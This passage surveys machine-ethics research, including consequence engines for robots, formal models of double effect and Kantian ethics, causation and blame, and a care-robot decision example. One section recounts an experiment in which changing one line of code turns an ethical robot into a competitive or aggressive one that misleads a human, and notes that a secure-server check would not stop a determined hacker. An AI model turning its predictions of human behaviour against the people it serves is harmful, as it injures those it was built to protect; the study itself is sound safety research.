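The gap between the two kinds of probability is called confounding. Here it arises because severity affects both notification and harm. Adjusting for severity removes the gap, provided that the records include any other common causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that if an action makes an event more likely in every subgroup, and does not change who belongs to which subgroup, it must make the event more likely overall. This explains why the reversal looks impossible. *Notes to Simpson's Paradox* follows Pearl in assuming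 that a decision-maker should model its own actions as interventions.

A module should adjust for some variables in the records but not others. Suppose the rows of the table showed whether the patient later received a strong second drug, instead of how severe the illness was. Nurses gave the drug to 90% of patients when notified and 2.5% when not. Notification would then affect patients partly through the drug, so adjusting for the drug would leave out part of the harm. If nothing influenced both notification and harm, the raw rates of 23.5% and 21.25% would be the right ones to compare, and the module would be right to block the call. The counts are the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no statistical test can tell such structures apart, so someone has to supply the causal assumptions.

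*Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of causal frameworks, also describes a decision-theoretic approach that states those assumptions using independence relations among decisions, observations and consequences rather than structural equations. Like structural models, it relies on mechanisms staying the same when someone intervenes.

### The consequence engine

Simulation is another way to predict what an action would cause. A programmer enters the robot's action directly, so the simulation does not use the action as evidence about the patient's condition. The forecasts can still be wrong, because they depend on the rules of motion or behaviour that someone has written into the simulation. Simulation suits moving bodies, whose behaviour engineers can describe in detail. For an illness, a small structural model with probabilities from medical records is usually more practical.

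The best-known example in machine ethics is the consequence engine that Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built for a small wheeled robot. It repeats the following loop:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. The engine takes one possible next action and simulates the robot carrying it out while the others move too.
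3. An evaluator scores the danger to each of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. After scoring every action, the engine applies a safety and ethics rule and passes the results to the robot's controller.

The consequence engine runs alongside the controller, which can operate without it. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, the engine acts as a governor that inhibits actions with bad consequences, and the designer decides whether "bad" means unsafe, unethical or contrary to an industrial standard.

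Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scores with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | human falls in |

Under the selection rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action, or actions, least dangerous to the human. The human's scores in the table differ, so the robot moves ahead right and causes a low-speed collision. The rule gives human safety absolute priority, so the robot would accept a danger of 10 to itself to reduce the human's danger from 4 to 3.

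Winfield and colleagues used a second robot, H, in place of the human and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. H drove straight towards the hole without sensing it. The ethical robot, A, had a goal on the far side. Twice a second, A's engine predicted the results of about 30 actions over the next ten seconds. Most of these actions were moves to points on a grid around the hole. A always avoided the hole when alone. With H present, A left its route in every run and drove into H's path. H's collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and A went on to its goal.

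Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, H2, so that two "humans" were heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A rescued one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014), also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

A clearly had time to save one of the robots, but the videos showed it starting towards one, turning almost at once towards the other, and reaching neither. Because the engine restarts its calculation every half second and keeps no record of its previous choice, a small change in the measured positions was enough to reverse its decision when the two rescues were equally urgent. The successes came from the same kind of noise. When the engine happened to detect danger to one robot first, A set off early enough to save it, and sometimes the other as well.

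A stored commitment would probably have prevented much of the dithering. But the engine wrongly assumed that H would travel in a perfectly straight line, and starting afresh without memory every half second let it correct the resulting errors. A designer who adds a commitment therefore has to decide what new evidence is strong enough to cancel it.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaker because they thought the choice between H and H2 should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable if the two people differ in some morally relevant way. If they do not, a coin toss is better than saving nobody, provided the robot sticks to the result. A reader's comment under Winfield's post quotes Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots break such ties this way.

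### From helpful to aggressive in one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield's later design, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), moved the engine into a separate "ethical layer" that checks behaviour before the robot carries it out. The layer contains a simulation module and an evaluation module. They tested it on two Nao robots, one of which again stood in for a human.

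The simulation module rests on a few explicit assumptions about the human: the person walks in a straight line to a goal, stops within half a metre of the robot, is less safe closer to the danger, and prefers the robot to follow orders. If *d* is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres, the person's safety is:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The predicted safety is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot and 0.92 half a metre away. If the person's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, which means being within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the evaluation module scores the action by the person's safety alone. Above that level, it scores the action by the robot's own safety and its obedience to orders, giving obedience more weight. The result is a version of Asimov's three laws, in which protecting people comes before obedience and obedience before self-preservation. In four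 experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous place when left to itself, went there when ordered, approached the danger to stop the human, and put off an order until it had done so.

To prevent small fluctuations in score from causing needless switching, the layer enforces the best action only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2. If two rescues had equal scores, neither would reach this margin, and a robot that had not yet started either might continue towards its original goal. None of the four experiments included a second endangered person.

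Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* how easily someone could turn such a robot against the person it was built to help. One Nao robot played a human choosing between a button that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. The other robot had the correct answer and could take one of five actions: stay still, go to either button, or point to either button. Its prediction module worked out which button the human was approaching and how each action would change the result. The researchers then altered the single line of code that defined a desirable outcome.

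| Version | What it maximises | Human heads for the right button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | human's outcome | does nothing | points to the right one |
| Competitive | its own outcome | goes for the reward itself | goes for the reward itself |
| Aggressive | minus the human's outcome | points to the wrong one | does nothing |

All three versions used the same prediction code. A robot must predict what would hurt people in order to protect them, but a robot designed to hurt them could use the same predictions. In the care robot example, a rule that minimises the probability of serious harm selects hiding the medicine, at 0.02, while a rule that maximises it selects waiting, at 0.30.

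Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation.

Other researchers doubt that possible misuse is a strong argument against ethical machines. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) answers a different paper, but some of its replies apply here. Erica Neely points out that people can misuse almost any object, and that nobody insists on making all objects light because someone might drop a heavy one on a passer-by. Adam Poulsen argues that the possibility of deliberate misuse is no reason to stop research. Winfield, another contributor, supports the research but remains sceptical about using such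 machines in the real world.

These replies are compatible with the experiment, since Vanderelst and Winfield asked for regulation and did not propose abandoning the research. Their claim that ethical robots could increase the risk of malpractice is harder to assess. It holds if the ethical layer gives the robot a model of human weaknesses that it would otherwise lack. But a robot that already predicts human behaviour to do its job can be turned against people with or without that layer.

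### Choosing when outcomes are uncertain

The robots in these experiments predicted a single outcome for each action. The care robot has only probabilities, so its designer must decide how to turn a probability of harm into a verdict. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) find problems with the usual methods.

Maximising expected utility requires someone to place all outcomes on one numerical scale. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which few people believe. Forbidding every action with any chance of harm is too strict, because even hiding the medicine has a 0.02 probability of harm and the care robot would have no permitted action. A threshold on the probability of harm avoids that problem, but there is no agreed way to set it. If the designer raises the threshold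 for actions with larger benefits, the rule starts to become another form of utilitarianism.

An alternative developed at the University of Manchester builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection. The agent considers each way an action could turn out and checks whether its choice would still be defensible in hindsight. Suppose someone offers you either an apple or a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still say that an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. If you take the apple, you have no such defence for passing up the chance. The method therefore favours the coin toss, without requiring you to decide how many apples a holiday is worth.

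In the program, every possible outcome of an action supplies an argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats that argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
2. Was this action more likely to violate that principle than the other action?

An action's acceptability is the total probability of its undefeated outcomes, and the program selects the action with the highest total. It also accepts rough estimates in words, such as "probable", which stands for 75%, give or take 12 points.

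Here is the result for the care robot with three principles: avoid serious harm, keep confidences and do not deceive.

| Action | Defeated outcomes | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | those with serious harm (0.30) | 0.70 |
| Remind the patient | those with serious harm (0.18) | 0.82 |
| Call the daughter | all, for breaking confidence | 0 |
| Notify the nurse | all, for breaking confidence | 0 |
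| Hide the medicine in food | all, for deceiving | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient, as it did under the permissive default. But the method does not weigh violations by how serious they are. Notifying the nurse is certain to break a confidence, so its acceptability is zero. If the only options were to notify or to remind, the robot would remind the patient even if doing so carried a 0.99 probability of serious harm.

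The same feature appears in the researchers' test, in which a university library's software can recommend a useful book to a student before an exam. By their figures, the recommendation raises the chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54, but it relies on other students' borrowing records, and there is a 0.05 chance that those students find out. When only passing counted, the program recommended the book. When discovery counted as five times as bad as passing was good, the expected value of recommending the book fell to 0.29, just below the 0.30 for not recommending it, so the program did not recommend it. Nor did it recommend the book once the researchers added a rule against misusing data, although the student would then probably fail.

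A later version lets the people responsible for a system rank the moral theories, and it evaluates whole policies instead of single actions. If avoiding harm ranks above confidentiality, and there are only those two options, the care robot would notify the nurse. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tests this version on a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal will probably die without it, while taking it puts Carla at a smaller risk. Each policy gets a non-acceptability score, the probability-weighted sum of the objections to its possible outcomes, so lower is better.

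| Ranking | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | wait | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing | steal | 0.237 |

The planner selects the policy with the lowest score even when every policy is open to objection, but the designer can still recognize the dilemma from a score above zero. The method of Nashed and colleagues may instead find that no policy is acceptable. The planner's main practical limit is computing time, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The insulin problem had only 286 combinations of state and time and took less than a tenth of a second to solve, but Kolker and colleagues recommend the current algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

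### Learned world models

Programmers wrote the simulators in Winfield's experiments by hand. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recorded examples to predict the next state from the current state and an action. In 2025 and 2026, developers were training such models on large collections of video and robot recordings. Learning from recordings makes prediction possible in scenes too complicated to describe in code, such as a cluttered kitchen.

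The ethical check can stay the same. The model predicts the result of each step, and the constraints remove the steps with forbidden results. The check's reliability then depends on the predictions. Waldner and colleagues' robot arm, for example, complied more often once it had perfect information about the cube's position.

Learned models are also harder to inspect. An engineer can read Vanderelst and Winfield's assumptions about the human and object to any of them, but a trained network doesn't list its assumptions. Winfield argues, in the paper with Poulsen and colleagues, that an elderly person should be able to ask a care robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, and get a plain answer. A robot with a learned model could run the scenario and report the result, but it would be harder to explain why the model predicted it.

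Training on records also reintroduces confounding. A network trained on the 10,000 patients without their severity would learn that notification is associated with slightly more harm. A million similar records would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the confounding. Including severity would let the network learn the four separate rates. Another remedy is to collect data in which actions are chosen at random, as in a randomised trial. A robot arm can practise this way by pushing a cube in random directions, but a care robot cannot choose at random which severely ill patients go without a nurse.

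## Judging actions by moral principles in a causal model

Two actions can carry the same probability of harm and still differ morally. In a problem published by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a variant without a side track, the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing someone off a bridge into its path, which kills that person. Either action kills one person and saves five, so a limit on the probability of harm would permit both or forbid both. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) points out that most people accept diverting the trolley but reject the push.

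One explanation is that the two deaths play different causal roles. The death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would survive even if that track were empty. The collision below the bridge is a means, since the trolley would not stop without it. A causal model can capture this difference because it records which effects cause which others. The care robot's case is similar. Hiding the medicine in food carries the lowest risk of serious harm, 0.02, but works only because the patient has a false belief about the food.

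### The causal agency model

The HERA project, whose name stands for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, built a software library that checks an action against several moral principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, represent each decision as a causal agency model with six components. For the diverted trolley, these are:

- A, the actions: throwing the switch (a₁) and doing nothing (a₂).
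- C, the consequences, each true or false: the one person dies (c₁) and the five die (c₂).
- F, the equations that determine the consequences: c₁ := a₁ and c₂ := ¬a₁.
- I, what the agent intends by each action. For throwing the switch this is {a₁, ¬c₂}: the agent intends to throw it and to prevent the five deaths.
- u, the utilities: −1 for c₁ and −5 for c₂, +1 and +5 if those deaths do not happen, and 0 for the actions themselves.
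- W, the options, each of which makes exactly one action true.

The equations must not form a loop, so that the program can compute every consequence from the action. In the model, a fact y is a but-for cause of a fact z, written y ⇝ z, if both are true and an intervention that made y false would make z false.

### Three principles and two trolleys

The utilitarian principle permits an option *w* if no alternative has a higher total utility:

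U(w) ≥ U(w′) for every option w′

Here U(w) adds up the utilities of everything that happens or fails to happen under *w*. The Pareto principle permits any option that no other option dominates. If G(w) is the set of good consequences of *w* and B(w) the set of bad ones, then *w* dominates w′ when

G(w′) ⊆ G(w) and B(w) ⊆ B(w′), and at least one of these pairs of sets differs

In words, *w* keeps every good consequence of w′, adds no bad one, and is better in at least one respect.

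The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, accepts harm as a side effect of a good action but not as a means. Lindner and colleagues give it five conditions for an action *a*:

1. The action itself is good or neutral: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended *c*.
3. The agent intends something good: u(c) > 0 for some intended *c*.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there is no c ⇝ d with u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0.
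5. The direct consequences of the action, meaning those of which it is a but-for cause, are good overall: their utilities add up to more than 0.

Lindner and colleagues do not model the push, but modelling it requires only one change to the equations. Let a₁ now be the push and c₁ the death of the person pushed from the bridge. The five die unless the trolley hits that person, so the equation for their deaths becomes c₂ := ¬c₁. The utilities and intentions stay the same.

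| Condition | Divert the trolley | Push the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | met: u(a₁) = 0 | met: u(a₁) = 0 |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | met: the agent intends a₁ and ¬c₂ | met: the agent intends a₁ and ¬c₂ |
| 3. Something good intended | met: u(¬c₂) = 5 | met: u(¬c₂) = 5 |
| 4. No bad means | met: with c₁ set to false, the five still live | **not met**: with c₁ set to false, the five die |
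| 5. Good overall | met: −1 + 5 = 4 | met: −1 + 5 = 4 |

Double effect therefore permits the diversion and forbids the push. The utilitarian principle requires the bystander to act in both cases, because acting scores 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. The Pareto principle permits either option in both cases, because each option harms someone whom the other would spare.

The principle of double effect is hard to apply to doing nothing. In these models, doing nothing has no direct consequences, so Lindner and colleagues list the principle as not applicable, although elsewhere in the paper they call doing nothing permissible. Read literally, condition 3 would forbid it, because an agent who does nothing intends no good consequence.

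### Treating someone as a means

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) formalises this principle by dropping the utilities and adding a list of the people involved. The model specifies the goals of each action, whom each action and consequence affects, and whether the effect is for better or worse.

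An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. Treating someone as a means has two possible readings:

- On Reading 1, the action brings about something that affects the person and that in turn helps to cause the goal.
- On Reading 2, any direct consequence of the action affects the person.

An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end. Diverting the trolley passes on Reading 1, because the death on the side track does not help to save the five. It fails on Reading 2, because the diversion affects the person on the side track, who gains nothing from its goal. The push fails on both readings. With the Kantian verdicts added, the results are:

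| Principle | Divert | Do nothing instead | Push | Do nothing instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Kantian, Reading 1 | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Kantian, Reading 2 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

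Given the same causal facts, the utilitarian principle permits only diverting, Reading 2 permits only doing nothing, and the Pareto principle permits both. Lindner and colleagues include several principles so that a robot can hesitate and ask a person when the principles conflict.

The Kantian rule can forbid an action that harms nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. All three benefit, and both utilitarianism and the principle of double effect permit the gift. The Kantian rule forbids it unless Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals. By the same logic, it forbids taking a taxi unless the driver's earnings are among the passenger's goals.

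For the care robot, the Kantian rule can also be more lenient than double effect. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that falsely tells an elderly man it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. Double effect forbids the lie, because his false belief is a bad means to his good health. It forbids hiding the medicine in food for the same reason. The Kantian model permits it on both readings, since the patient whom the robot deceives is also the person whose health is the goal. This is a strange result, because Kant thought the duty to be truthful had no exceptions. Bentzen and Lindner say they aim for an interpretation of Kant precise enough to give verdicts, not for a correct one. They also admit their model cannot explain Kant's view that people ought to develop their talents. The basic rule also doesn't require anyone to rescue a drowning person, so they add a principle that the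 agent should choose, among permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people.

### When the but-for test fails

All these verdicts depend on what counts as a cause. Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, such as one patient's fall, rather than what causes falls in general. The but-for test often gives the right answer, but it fails when a second cause would have produced the same effect if the first had not occurred. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she had not thrown. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

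A definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repairs this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a version in which X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
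3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.

HERA uses the simpler but-for test. In another of its dilemmas, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest one overboard. That passenger will die either way, so the throw is not a but-for cause of the death. Lindner and colleagues use this to explain why double effect permits the throw. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, the throw did cause the death, because the passenger would live if the throw were removed while the boat was held afloat. Double effect would still permit it, because in the model the throw keeps the boat afloat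 and the death does not help to do so. But a simple rule against causing deaths would permit the throw under the but-for test and forbid it under Halpern and Pearl's definition.

### From a chain of events to a verdict

Berreby and colleagues represent when events happen, which HERA's equations do not. They describe the world in an action language, a logic for stating which events change which facts. Some events are actions, while others occur automatically as soon as their preconditions hold, such as a train moving to the next section of track or hitting anyone there. The program traces causes through a chain in which an event causes the facts it produces, and those facts cause any event for which they are preconditions. Suzy's throw is part of such a chain, so it counts as a cause regardless of what Billy would have done.

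Berreby and colleagues wrote this 2015 program partly in response to earlier work by Pereira and Saptawijaya, whose program labels the killing intentional in the push case and unintentional in the diversion case. Berreby and colleagues object that this label gives the program the moral answer in advance. They write one description of the tracks, the train and the people without moral terms, then apply moral rules to it.

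Their rules also define prevention. One event prevents a second if it removes a condition the second needed, all the second event's other conditions were met, and the second event does not occur. Pushing the person causes a crash, which is bad because it ends a life, and that crash prevents the one that would have killed five. The program rules out the push because it uses a bad event as a means to a good result. When the agent throws the switch, the switch itself prevents the crash on the main track, and the death on the side track prevents nothing. Given a choice between the two actions, the program selects the switch. It does not represent intention separately, because Berreby and colleagues assume that anyone who uses a harm as a means also intends it.

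The next version made moral theories interchangeable. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides the program into four models, one each for events, causes, what is good and what is right. In the paper's example, a doctor chooses among three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. The last two columns of the table score the results under two theories of the good. If good means being helpful, a cure counts +1, a death −1 and no change 0. If it means respecting the right to life, every patient the treatment does not kill counts +1.

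| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Score for helpfulness | Score for right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Utilitarianism selects Gamma on the first theory of what is good and Alpha on the second. Double effect forbids Gamma on both, because 30 of the cured patients survive only thanks to organs from the 30 who died. It forbids Alpha on the first theory but permits it on the second. Changing the theory of what is good can therefore change the verdicts even when the medical facts and the moral principle stay the same.

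*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) adds omissions and distinguishes causing an event from enabling someone's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat then harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables it. A care robot that calls the nurse enables the nurse's visit but does not cause it. The program can also test whether an outcome would have happened anyway. If so, the agent is usually less to blame, as when a driver hits someone crossing a busy highway whom the next car would certainly have hit. But a gangster who commits a murder cannot excuse it by saying that a colleague would have done it.

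*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) replaces its predecessor's account of causation with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition was a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, two factories discharge wastewater into a lake at the same time, and either discharge alone would pollute the water too heavily for a village's treatment plant. Neither factory counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the other's discharge would have been enough, but both count under the NESS test, because each belongs to such a set. If one factory had polluted the lake a few hours earlier, it alone would have been the cause.

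The 2015 program cannot express this case directly. It allows only one automatic event at a time, and an event needs all its preconditions, so a modeller cannot write "wastewater from either factory". The successor allows simultaneous events and alternative preconditions, and Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program finds exactly the causes their definition specifies. They reject Halpern and Pearl's approach because it uses situations that break the model's rules, such as neither Suzy nor Billy throwing. Their own framework treats the world as deterministic, so it could not represent the care robot's probabilities.

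### Intention and blame

Some moral principles require a program to distinguish intending a harm from using it as a means. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track curves back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. The collision is a means, so double effect forbids throwing the switch, but most philosophers consider it permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. A program that equates means with intentions, as the 2015 one does, cannot apply this doctrine.

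*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes the doctrine in a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends. An action passes if a theorem prover can show that it brings a net benefit above a set threshold, that the agent intends some good effect, and that no bad effect is a means to a good one. The prover must also find no proof that the action is forbidden or that the agent intends any bad effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to add a condition that the agent would prefer not to be in the situation at all, but they leave this for later work because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning. They suggest using the conditions to build a new system or to check any existing one that exposes the necessary information, including a neural network.

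Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether a harm is a means differently from HERA. Their program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the trolley problem, the five still survive without the person on the side track, so that person's death is a side effect. The five die if the person on the bridge is removed, which makes that death a means. They call the definition far from perfect. If someone breaks a window with a bat, for example, deleting everything involved in the blow also deletes the window.

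All these programs either need a person to state the agent's intentions or infer them from the means it uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive them from the agent's preferences. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. A bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people would still divert it if this had no effect on the person on the side track, and therefore does not intend that person's death. The definition assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so a program can calculate what the agent would have done. This suits robots whose designers have written down a utility function, but is harder to apply to a neural network without an explicit one.

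Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. For a bad outcome φ, they compare the chosen action *a* with each alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

blame relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(cost(a′) − cost(a), 0)) / N

The overall degree of blame is the highest value over all the alternatives. The cost term reduces blame when the better alternative would have demanded a lot. For instance, someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying deserves little blame for the stranger's death. N must exceed every cost, and a larger N makes costs matter less.

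If the care robot waits and all actions cost the same, its blame for serious harm is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, because hiding the medicine would have been safest. Now suppose that deceiving the patient and breaking a confidence each cost 5, the other actions cost nothing, and N is 10. The robot's blame is then 0.14 compared with hiding the medicine, and 0.12 compared with reminding the patient, calling the daughter or notifying the nurse. Its overall blame is the highest of these, 0.14. If N were 100, it would be about 0.27. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

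Blame in this sense does not distinguish the two trolley cases. If the actions have equal costs in the model, the agent's degree of blame for the one death is 1 whether the agent diverts the trolley or pushes the person, because doing nothing would have avoided that death. Any difference between the cases has to come from intention or the causal role of the death.

### Lies and honest mistakes

Robots also affect people by what they say. A formal model from October 2026 covers this case. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, classify statements by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true:

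| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

Suppose the daughter asks whether the patient took the medicine. If the robot knows the patient missed the dose and says yes, it tells an objective lie. If the patient has since taken the pill without the robot noticing, the same answer is an erroneous lie.

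The model stores the speaker's beliefs separately from the facts and applies the same causal rules to both. It can therefore derive both the consequences the speaker expects and those that actually follow. Icard and colleagues test this on a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Pablo's captors want to find and kill his comrade Ramon, who Pablo believes is at his family's house. Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false. Under further questioning he names the cemetery, intending to mislead them, but Ramon happens to be there and they kill him.

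| Moral theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Kant: never lie | forbidden | forbidden |
| Constant: a would-be murderer has no right to the truth | permitted | permitted |
| Lying is allowed if honesty would be worse | permitted | permitted |
| Best expected consequences | permitted, if Pablo also tries to escape | forbidden |
| Best actual consequences | permitted | forbidden |

The second row follows the writer Benjamin Constant, whose view Kant attacked in 1797. It gives the same verdicts as the third row here, but the two theories disagree in a variant where Pablo lies to a friend who has a private motive for killing Ramon but is not, in the model's terms, a murderer by nature. Constant's exception does not apply in this variant, so his theory forbids the lie, while the theory in the third row still permits it. Icard and colleagues produced the variant by deleting the facts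 that label the listener a murderer, without changing any rule.

The model uses a mismatch between belief and statement as a stand-in for an intention to deceive. It also treats anything a speaker does not believe as something the speaker believes is false. A robot that guessed whether the patient had taken the dose would therefore count as lying, though it would be more accurate to say that the robot did not know.

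### How much the modeller decides

The main objection to all these systems is that whoever writes the model can determine the verdict by choosing the variables, utilities and intentions. Three changes to the trolley models show how easily this happens under HERA's version of double effect.

- Give throwing the switch a utility of −1, on the grounds that it kills someone. The diversion now fails condition 1.
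- Add the death on the side track to the list of intentions. The diversion now fails condition 2.
- In the push, replace c₁ with two variables, "the trolley hits the person" and "the person dies", and give a negative utility only to the death. The impact stops the trolley, and the death contributes nothing. Condition 4 is now met, and double effect permits the push.

Changing the intentions is legitimate if the agent really wants the person dead. The third change is more troubling because both versions describe the same event correctly. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness: an agent can nearly always claim to have intended only something very close to the harm. The care robot can exploit this too. Double effect forbids notifying the nurse if the bad consequence is that the nurse learns a secret, because that is a means to getting help. It may permit the call if the bad consequence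 is that the patient loses trust in the robot, which is a side effect.

One of several replies comes from Lindner and colleagues, who concede that building the models by hand is a limitation and propose that robots learn some of the content. In their example, a robot does not know whether baking a cake is good or whether killing three people is good, and it starts with equal belief in all four combinations of values. After it observes one person praising a cake and another condemning a killing, its confidence that utilitarianism permits baking rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its confidence that utilitarianism permits killing falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But the robot learns only the utilities this way. The objection mostly concerns causes and intentions, and Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about those for future work.

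A better reply is to restrict how people write the models. Sarmiento and colleagues argue that throwing the switch should directly affect only the trolley's movement, with any deaths following through the causal chain. This rules out the first change, where a modeller lists the death as a built-in effect of the action and so makes it look like shooting someone. Berreby and colleagues use a single description of the tracks for both the switch and the push, which also makes it harder to adjust the model to produce a preferred answer in one case.

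Neither restriction solves the problem of closeness. In the 2015 program, one event, the crash, both kills the person and stops the train. If a modeller divided the crash into an impact and a later death, and counted only the death as bad, the program would no longer detect a bad means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test avoids this problem by removing the whole person from the scene. It classifies the death as a means however finely the modeller divides the crash, but this approach also leads to mistakes in cases like the window and the bat.

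Bentzen and Lindner treat the modeller's freedom as an advantage, since a formal framework lets them define both readings of "means" precisely and leave the choice to whoever applies it. That is reasonable for a tool that helps people discuss moral problems, one of the uses they have in mind, but less reassuring for a robot that acts on the verdict. The robot's developers could at least run each case with both a coarse and a fine description of the harmful event, and ask a person to review any action whose verdict changes.

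## Placing the veto and deciding what follows a refusal

Suppose the care robot's only rule is that it must not deceive the patient. Of its five actions, only hiding the medicine in food breaks the rule. The robot's choice still depends on how the designer builds the rule into the decision. The designer can remove deceptive actions before the proposer chooses, check the proposer's choice afterwards, or subtract a penalty from the task value of any deceptive action and then let the proposer choose freely.

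| Arrangement | Proposer's choice | What the robot does | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the choice | daughter and nurse tied at 4 | calls one of them | 0.06 |
| Veto after the choice, then wait | hide the medicine, at 6 | waits | 0.30 |
| Penalty of 1 for deception | hide the medicine, at 6 − 1 = 5 | hides the medicine | 0.02 |
| Penalty of 3 for deception | daughter and nurse tied at 4 | calls one of them | 0.06 |

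The filter leaves two actions tied at the top, so the robot needs a tie-breaker. The veto has a worse result for the patient because the robot falls back on waiting, the riskiest of the five actions, even though two honest actions with a risk of 0.06 are available. The veto module evaluates only the one proposal it receives and doesn't compare it with the alternatives.

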